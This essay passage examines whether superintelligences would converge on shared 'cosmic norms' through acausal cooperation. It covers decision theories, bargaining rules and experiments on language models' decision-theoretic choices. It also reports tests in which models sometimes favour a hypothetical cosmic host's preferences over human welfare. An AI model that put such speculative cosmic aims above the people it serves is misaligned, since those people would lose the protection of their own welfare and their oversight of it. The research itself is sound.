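The machine might also notice that it was beginning to care about the norms and stop itself. Gallow finds this plausible in simple cases. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between two prizes, or change her desires so that she is sure to choose the first prize. If her current desires were picked at random, she is more likely to prefer keeping them, because she can then choose whichever prize she now prefers. But Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right,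 a perfectly rational paperclip machine might let itself come to care about the norms it follows.

The machine might equally become attached to something else. Bostrom allows that people can internalize norms they wrongly believe to be their community's, and a machine could make the same mistake about cosmic norms. Its values would depend on what it had practiced and been rewarded for, whether or not those things were worth valuing.

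Even if intrinsification worked everywhere, and every superintelligence came to care about cosmic norms for their own sake, this would not show that intelligence itself leads to shared values. Testing that would require a superintelligence that had always known it was alone and had nobody to please. It would come to care about morality anyway if the moral convergence claim is true, but it would keep its original goal, such as making paperclips, if only the incentive argument is right.

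## The convergence assumptions that the incentive argument still makes

The incentive argument doesn't need superintelligences to share values, because one that wants only paperclips can still have a reason to follow cosmic norms. But for them all to have a reason to follow the same norms, they must be alike in other ways. Their decision theories must take into account correlations between their own choices and those of other agents, at least when dealing with agents they cannot affect. They also need goals that distant agents can help with, similar beliefs about who those agents are, and the same way of dividing the gains from cooperation. If intelligence doesn't produce all of these similarities, some superintelligences will have no reason to follow the norms.

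### Agreeing and trading

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* considers how people might reach a very good future once they have advanced AI. They might converge, with most people with power working out what makes the future good and wanting to bring it about. Or they might compromise, keeping their different aims and trading. Convergence requires people to care about doing whatever is best. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor but not about doing whatever is best.

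The case of a global dictator shows the difference. If convergence is likely, even a dictator might bring about a very good future by reflecting on what is good and acting on the answer. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this. But neither a dictator with no rivals nor a superintelligence alone in the cosmos has anyone to compromise with.

Forethought argues against expecting convergence. People now agree that things like health are valuable, but health is useful for almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure diseases. With much better technology, they would want very different lives for people, and the first might favor a uniform bliss in which people had hardly any preferences left. More reflection might not bring the two together. Two people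 who start at the same spot are still close after each walks 10 meters, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles.

None of this prevents a compromise, because people with different aims can trade. But superintelligences that trade without contact still have to agree on how to trade, and reflection could make them diverge on that too. Minds that began differently might reach different conclusions about decision theory or fair division even after a million years of thought.

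### Could a causal agent reason its way into cooperating?

An agent that follows causal decision theory sees no gain in helping agents it cannot affect. But a superintelligence could rewrite itself, and a causal agent sometimes has good reason to adopt a different decision theory.

Suppose on Monday the paperclip machine can change how it makes decisions. On Tuesday a predictor that is right 99% of the time will scan it and set up Newcomb's problem. If the machine has become a one-boxer by then, it can expect $990,000. Otherwise it can expect $11,000. The change affects what the predictor sees, so causal theory recommends it. Now suppose another predictor scanned the machine on Sunday. Nothing the machine does on Monday can affect what that predictor put in the box, so becoming a one-boxer in this case would cost it $1,000 and gain it nothing.

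The machine's best new rule, by its own standard, is to take one box if the prediction depends on a scan made after the change, and both boxes if the scan came earlier. The new rule gives it no reason to change the rule further, so if it reconsiders Sunday's boxes on Wednesday, it will still take both.

A civilization that the machine can never affect is in the same position as Sunday's predictor, no matter when the machine makes the change. A self-improving causal agent could therefore become a very reliable partner to everyone it might meet and still give nothing to anyone else.

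Even on causal decision theory, the machine can have a reason to cooperate if a distant civilization predicts it by simulating it in detail, because it may be unable to tell whether it is the original or the simulation. Suppose it thinks each is equally likely. If the original spares a planet, it makes 2 fewer units of paperclips. If the simulated machine spares the planet, the civilization makes 10 units. The simulation's choice causes the civilization to make those paperclips, so the expected gain from sparing the planet is ½ × 10 − ½ × 2, or 4 units. But this works only with civilizations that can and do run such simulations, so it gives the machine no reason to cooperate with agents that merely resemble it.

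### Why "doing better" doesn't settle it

Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that which decision theory does best depends on how we measure success. This complicates the argument that, because cooperators seem to end up with more of what they want, perhaps any superintelligence that cared about results would adopt the theory that does best. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, among people who can see a million dollars in the second box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take only the second. Among everyone who enters the experiment, one-boxers do much better, because they are far more likely to find the million. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which comparison matters.

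The same happens with blackmail. Someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers rarely threaten people who would refuse. People who would refuse may do better overall, but among those already threatened, the ones who pay do much better. Schwarz thinks refusing would be insane, but grants that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

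A fairer test might be to ask which rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the best results over its whole life, but the answer depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone powerful punished agents for using functional decision theory, the engineer would be wise to choose another rule. In one of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he values existing very highly. So the theory recommends having the child, and he ends up with a worse life than a causal reasoner would.

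A superintelligence that judges its actions by what they cause could accept that a cosmos full of cooperators would contain more paperclips than a cosmos full of defectors, but it would object that its own cooperation makes no paperclips anywhere else. To persuade it by comparing the two cosmoses, we would first have to persuade it to choose as if it were choosing for everyone, which is the point in dispute. Greater intelligence would help it apply either standard, but it is unclear whether greater intelligence would lead it to change standards.

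### Caring about places one will never reach

Suppose one machine wants as many paperclips as possible anywhere, and another wants as many as possible within a million light-years of where it was built. They may be equally intelligent, follow the same decision theory and agree on every fact. If a civilization beyond that distance makes paperclips in return for good conduct, only the first machine gets anything it wants.

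The central difficulty for the incentive argument is that it applies only to agents that care about distant places. Such caring is part of an agent's final goal, so the orthogonality thesis allows superintelligences that lack it. The argument might show that many or even most superintelligences would follow cosmic norms, but it cannot show that all of them would.

The incentive argument has a problem similar to the moral realist's. In both, intelligence may not make a machine care about what it knows. A machine can know that killing is wrong, or what distant civilizations would do in return for its restraint, without caring about either.

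But the incentive argument requires only that the paperclip machine's existing desire for paperclips has no spatial limit, whereas the realist needs the machine to gain a new concern that outweighs that desire. Desires without such a limit may be common, because "as many paperclips as possible" is a simpler goal than one that also specifies a place, and designers might have no reason to add the restriction.

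On the other hand, many ordinary goals have boundaries. Parents want their own children to do well, and factory managers want their own factories to meet their targets. A system that learned its goals by doing tasks for particular people might care only about results near them. Nobody knows whether goals with or without boundaries would be more common among superintelligences.

A machine that cares only about its own region also has no reason to broaden its goal. Bostrom suggested that an evidential reasoner might adopt altruistic goals because doing so would be evidence that similar distant agents were doing the same. But this machine would use up steel in its region by acting altruistically, and any benefits from the distant agents' altruism would fall outside the region it cares about.

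Even a goal without boundaries can be hard to trade over. A machine that wants as few paperclips as possible can't offer a deal on paperclips to one that wants as many as possible. Another machine might have an absolute rule against using matter for anything but paperclips, so no reward could persuade it to make a thumbtack. Treutlein's main results also assume that an agent can value what happens in each region separately and then add up the values. This works for someone who wants the greatest total well-being, but not for someone who wants the highest average, because whether a fairly happy life here raises the average depends on how happy everyone elsewhere is.

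### Beliefs about strangers

Superintelligences would probably come to agree about physics, because they could test their theories. But they could not observe regions whose light never reaches them, so their beliefs about who lives there would depend on their views on how often life arises, how often civilizations lose control of their machines, and how an observer should reason from its own existence. Two superintelligences with the same evidence about physics could still disagree on these questions.

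These disagreements matter because, in Treutlein's model, what an agent can expect from trade depends on how common it thinks each kind of agent is. Treutlein gives all the agents the same starting beliefs and says relaxing this assumption is important future work.

Perfect reasoners with the same starting beliefs can still disagree, because each has itself as evidence. Suppose all machines start out thinking it equally likely that 90% of machines make paperclips and 10% make thumbtacks, or the other way around. If a paperclip machine treats itself as a randomly chosen machine, it becomes 90% confident that paperclip makers are the majority. It then expects 82% of machines to make paperclips (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 18% to make thumbtacks. A thumbtack machine reasons in the same way and expects the reverse.

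With the earlier payoffs, where a cooperator gives up 4 units of its own product to make 7 of the other, an agent gains from a deal only if it thinks more than about 36% of machines are of the other kind. Both machines would have accepted the deal at even odds, but at 18% both refuse. If they could meet, each would be evidence to the other, and they would return to even odds. Since they can't, the deal works only if the machines ignore what they have learned from their own existence. This is another form of updatelessness, which an intelligent machine need not have.

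### The same way of dividing the gains

Even if all cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions, as Oesterheld recommends, they still have to agree on the weights.

Suppose that by cooperating, the paperclip and staple machines can get 20 extra tons of staples and no extra paperclips. They can also have more paperclips, up to 8 extra tons, but each ton of paperclips means 2 fewer tons of staples. Four rules for choosing a compromise give four different answers:

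| Rule | Extra paperclips (tons) | Extra staples (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total weight | 0 | 20 |
| Nash | 5 | 10 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| Nash, with the paperclip machine counting three times as much | 7.5 | 5 |

The first rule is a sum with equal weights. It gives the paperclip machine nothing, and its result depends on the choice of units. If the machines counted staples in units of ten tons, the largest sum would come from 8 tons of paperclips and 4 tons of staples. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the gains, does not depend on the units.

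The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does too. It gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained (here about 56%). The two solutions can respond differently when options disappear. If the machines could get at most 6 extra tons of paperclips instead of 8, the Nash solution would still be 5 and 10, because the lost options weren't the ones chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would change to 3.75 and 12.5, because the paperclip machine's largest possible gain would be smaller. Both responses are reasonable. A superintelligence could prove which solution follows from which principles, but it would still have to guess which principles other superintelligences prefer.

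A machine that guesses wrong about how the other weights their products can lose most of its gains from cooperation. Suppose two machines want different products, and each controls one unit of matter in its own region. Each values the matter used for its product in each region at the square root of the amount. Without cooperation, each gets a value of 1. If both give the two products equal weight, each gets about 1.41. If each gives its own product three times as much weight, each gets only 1.26. If one machine favors its own product this way while the other weights the two equally, the first gets 1.66 and the second gets 1.02, hardly more than without cooperation.

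Weights based on power and equal weights can both leave a machine worse off than it would be alone, though weights based on power may seem more realistic. If both machines counted the first machine's product three times as much, the second would get only 0.63 and would do better alone. If the first machine controlled 9 units of matter instead of 1, equal weights would leave it with 2.83, while it could get 3 alone. The Nash solution avoids both problems because it divides only what the machines gain from a deal, so a stronger machine keeps its advantage without getting extra weight.

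The machines would also need to agree on what happens to anyone who leaves the compromise. Treutlein proves that, when each region's value can be counted separately and added up, there is always some compromise that no group would want to leave. This proof is for groups that expect the remaining members to respond by doing the worst they can to those who leave, while still serving the remaining members' own goals efficiently. If groups instead expect everyone else to stop cooperating and pursue their own goals separately, there may be no such compromise.

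Treutlein hopes that the Nash solution is well enough supported to stand out as the obvious choice. This is plausible because there are few simple candidates, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are close in the table. But it depends on what seems obvious to very different minds, and our only evidence about what seems obvious comes from humans.

### Is partial agreement enough?

A defender can reply that agreement about rational choice is still much more likely than agreement about values. Agents could want almost anything, but there are only a few serious decision theories and bargaining rules. Every agent also needs some way of making decisions, whatever it wants, so both designers and self-improving machines have a reason to think hard about how to choose well. The disagreement among human specialists may only show that the subject is too hard for us.

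The defender can add that not every superintelligence has to agree. If one in a hundred met all the conditions, a large enough cosmos would still contain a huge number of them, and they could cooperate with each other and ignore the rest.

This is a good reply to someone who says that cosmic norms could not exist. But it allows several groups with different norms. Superintelligences that favored the Nash solution might cooperate among themselves, while others followed a different compromise. It is also less reassuring to people who share a planet with one particular superintelligence, since they need that one to meet the conditions. If 80% of superintelligences met each of the four conditions, and the conditions were independent, only 41% would meet all four. For half to meet all four, each condition would have to hold for about 84%. The true share could be higher if the conditions tend to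 occur together, for example because the same kind of training produces them.

### What language models choose

Current AI models provide some evidence on whether better reasoners come to favor the same decision theory. The main test is DTBench, a set of questions about predictors and near-copies, written mostly by Oesterheld. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that 407 of the questions test whether a model can reason correctly about such situations, including what each theory recommends. Another 130 ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would take one box. Epoch AI notes in its description of the benchmark that the attitude questions have no objectively correct answers.

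Anthropic's model Fable 5 answers 98% of the first kind of question correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing. It understands the theories about as well as the test can measure, but its score doesn't show which of them it will follow.

Oesterheld and colleagues released an earlier version of the test in 2024 and found that models that understood the theories better tended to favor evidential theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports the same trend among the company's recent models. Models also favored evidential theory more when they had more computing power for reasoning. These findings are the best experimental support for the defender's view that intelligence leads to a decision theory that counts correlation.

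But it is less clear which theory the models are moving toward. Anthropic looked at 102 answers in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that evidential theory would recommend the same choice, and it always made that choice. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory agreed with causal theory and not with evidential theory, and it followed functional theory in 10.

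In one of these cases, a perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million. The predictor sends it only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal that costs $150 million and the agent will refuse. Paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so evidential theory recommends it. But paying can't prevent a scandal, and someone who never pays gets the letter only when there is a scandal anyway. Mythos 5 refused to pay, but it had recognized the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and recalled which answer they defend, so it may have been repeating what it had read.

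In comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of another Anthropic model, members of the DTBench team say that evidential and functional decision theory agree on almost every question in the set. The trend is therefore equally good evidence of a move toward either theory. The team tentatively plans to add questions that measure updatelessness separately. Those questions would be more useful here, because a superintelligence that is not updateless may stop cooperating once it knows enough about everyone else.

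The models may also agree because they learned from the same texts. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal check of the leading models, found that all of them take one box. It suggests that one-boxing may be more common among people who write about decision theory online. A superintelligence built by another species would not have learned from human writing such as LessWrong posts.

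### Training can change a model's decision theory

Training can also move a model in the other direction, as *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* shows. In its experiment, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy could in effect give up 1 point so that the other gained 2. In each round of training, the model produced 16 answers to the same prompt, and each answer's score was its average result against the other 15. The training then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average.

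Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate. Each cooperator scores about −0.07 and each defector about 1.07, so the training reinforces defection, even though all 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated. After 70 rounds of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal theory is correct. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers changed from the evidential choice to the causal one and 2 changed the other way.

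The experimenters designed the training to produce this effect efficiently. They say the pressure toward causal theory may be much weaker in more general training with several agents, but that developers may also do far more of that training. Nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect would be, and developers might be able to override it. But the experiment shows that a model's views on decision theory can depend on what its training happened to reward. A superintelligence that emerged from fierce competition among copies might have learned to ignore the correlations that the incentive argument relies on.

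Models also differ in how they respond to learning that another player resembles them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. They recorded ten choices at each level. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the shift to cooperation happening by 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even against an exact match. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, but went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose more or less at random throughout.

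The six models that changed seem to have cooperated for the kind of reason the incentive argument requires. Their written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs and rarely the welfare of both players, and they appealed to superrationality more often as similarity rose. But some of the cooperation had little to do with real similarity. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores that were random noise.

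Cooperation was also much harder to get with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why similarity guarantees less in large groups. Suppose each player thinks that any other player would copy its change of strategy with probability b. In a stable outcome, a player can fall short of what it would get if everyone made the best common choice by at most

R × (1 − b^(n−1)),

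where n is the number of players and R is the difference between a player's best and worst payoffs. If b is 0.99, the largest possible shortfall is 1% of R with two players but 63% with a hundred. Large groups may still do well, since this is only a limit on how badly things can go. But near-perfect similarity no longer guarantees a good outcome in a group that size, and the cosmos may contain far more agents than that.

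### Giving models a constitution for the cosmos

In *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a companion to the essay on the cosmic host, ukc10014 tested whether models instructed to take cosmic norms seriously would act on them. The project began with a 37-clause constitution based on an early one from Anthropic. Six AI delegates proposed changes to each clause. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five delegates represented ethical traditions such as Kantianism and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the cosmic host. The project then combined their proposals into two constitutions, one for a superintelligence that gives the host's existence a 10% probability and one for a superintelligence that gives it 90%.

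Models then read 30 scenarios drawn from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each, they chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences. Without a constitution, Opus 4.5 leaned strongly toward human welfare and GPT-5.1 toward reducing suffering. Of the three models, Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences most often, but only 18% of the time.

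The 90% constitution affected the models differently. Gemini 3 Pro's choices for the host rose by 17 percentage points, to 35%. Opus 4.5 chose human welfare 18 points less often, but it mostly shifted to reducing suffering and chose the host only 4 points more often. GPT-5.1 chose the host less often. The 10% constitution reduced Gemini's choices for the host by 15 points. Most tests used three runs, or 90 choices, so a change of 4 points is only about four answers.

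Even models that accept the same principles may disagree about what cosmic norms require. In one scenario, a machine that serves cosmic coordination runs on the intense suffering of trillions of simulated beings. The 90% constitution favors cooperation but also gives priority to preventing severe suffering, and two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3 drew opposite conclusions from it. One chose to keep the machine running. The other, which reasoned at length before answering, chose to stop the suffering on the grounds that tolerating it would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation.

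ukc10014 also tried a constitution with no mention of aliens, simulations or human welfare, which kept only ideas about choosing policies that everyone could follow. Gemini 3 Pro's choices for the host rose by 25 points over the baseline, more than with the 90% constitution. This suggests that it was responding to the reasoning rather than to talk of aliens. But the shorter constitution also lacked the rule about severe suffering, which may explain part of the difference. A useful check would be to give Gemini a constitution of similar length and structure with its reasoning scrambled.

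On questions like Newcomb's problem, the 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro 29 points toward evidential decision theory and Opus 4.5 12 points. Opus became noticeably more willing to give weight to correlation in its decisions but hardly more willing to follow the host. If a superintelligence responded the same way, getting it to accept the right decision theory would not be enough to make it follow cosmic norms.

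These experiments are better evidence about training than about superintelligence. The models answer questions about what is recognizably a story, and other models wrote the stories and the constitutions. Agreement among the models is weak evidence that alien minds would agree, because the models were trained on much of the same human writing. Their disagreements show that present abilities don't lead to a single view, but more intelligent models might still agree. A better test would be to train copies of one model to hold different decision theories, then make all the copies more capable without rewarding any particular theory. If the copies came to agree again, that would support the defender's view that intelligence supplies the decision theory, but it wouldn't show whether a machine would care about anything beyond its own region.
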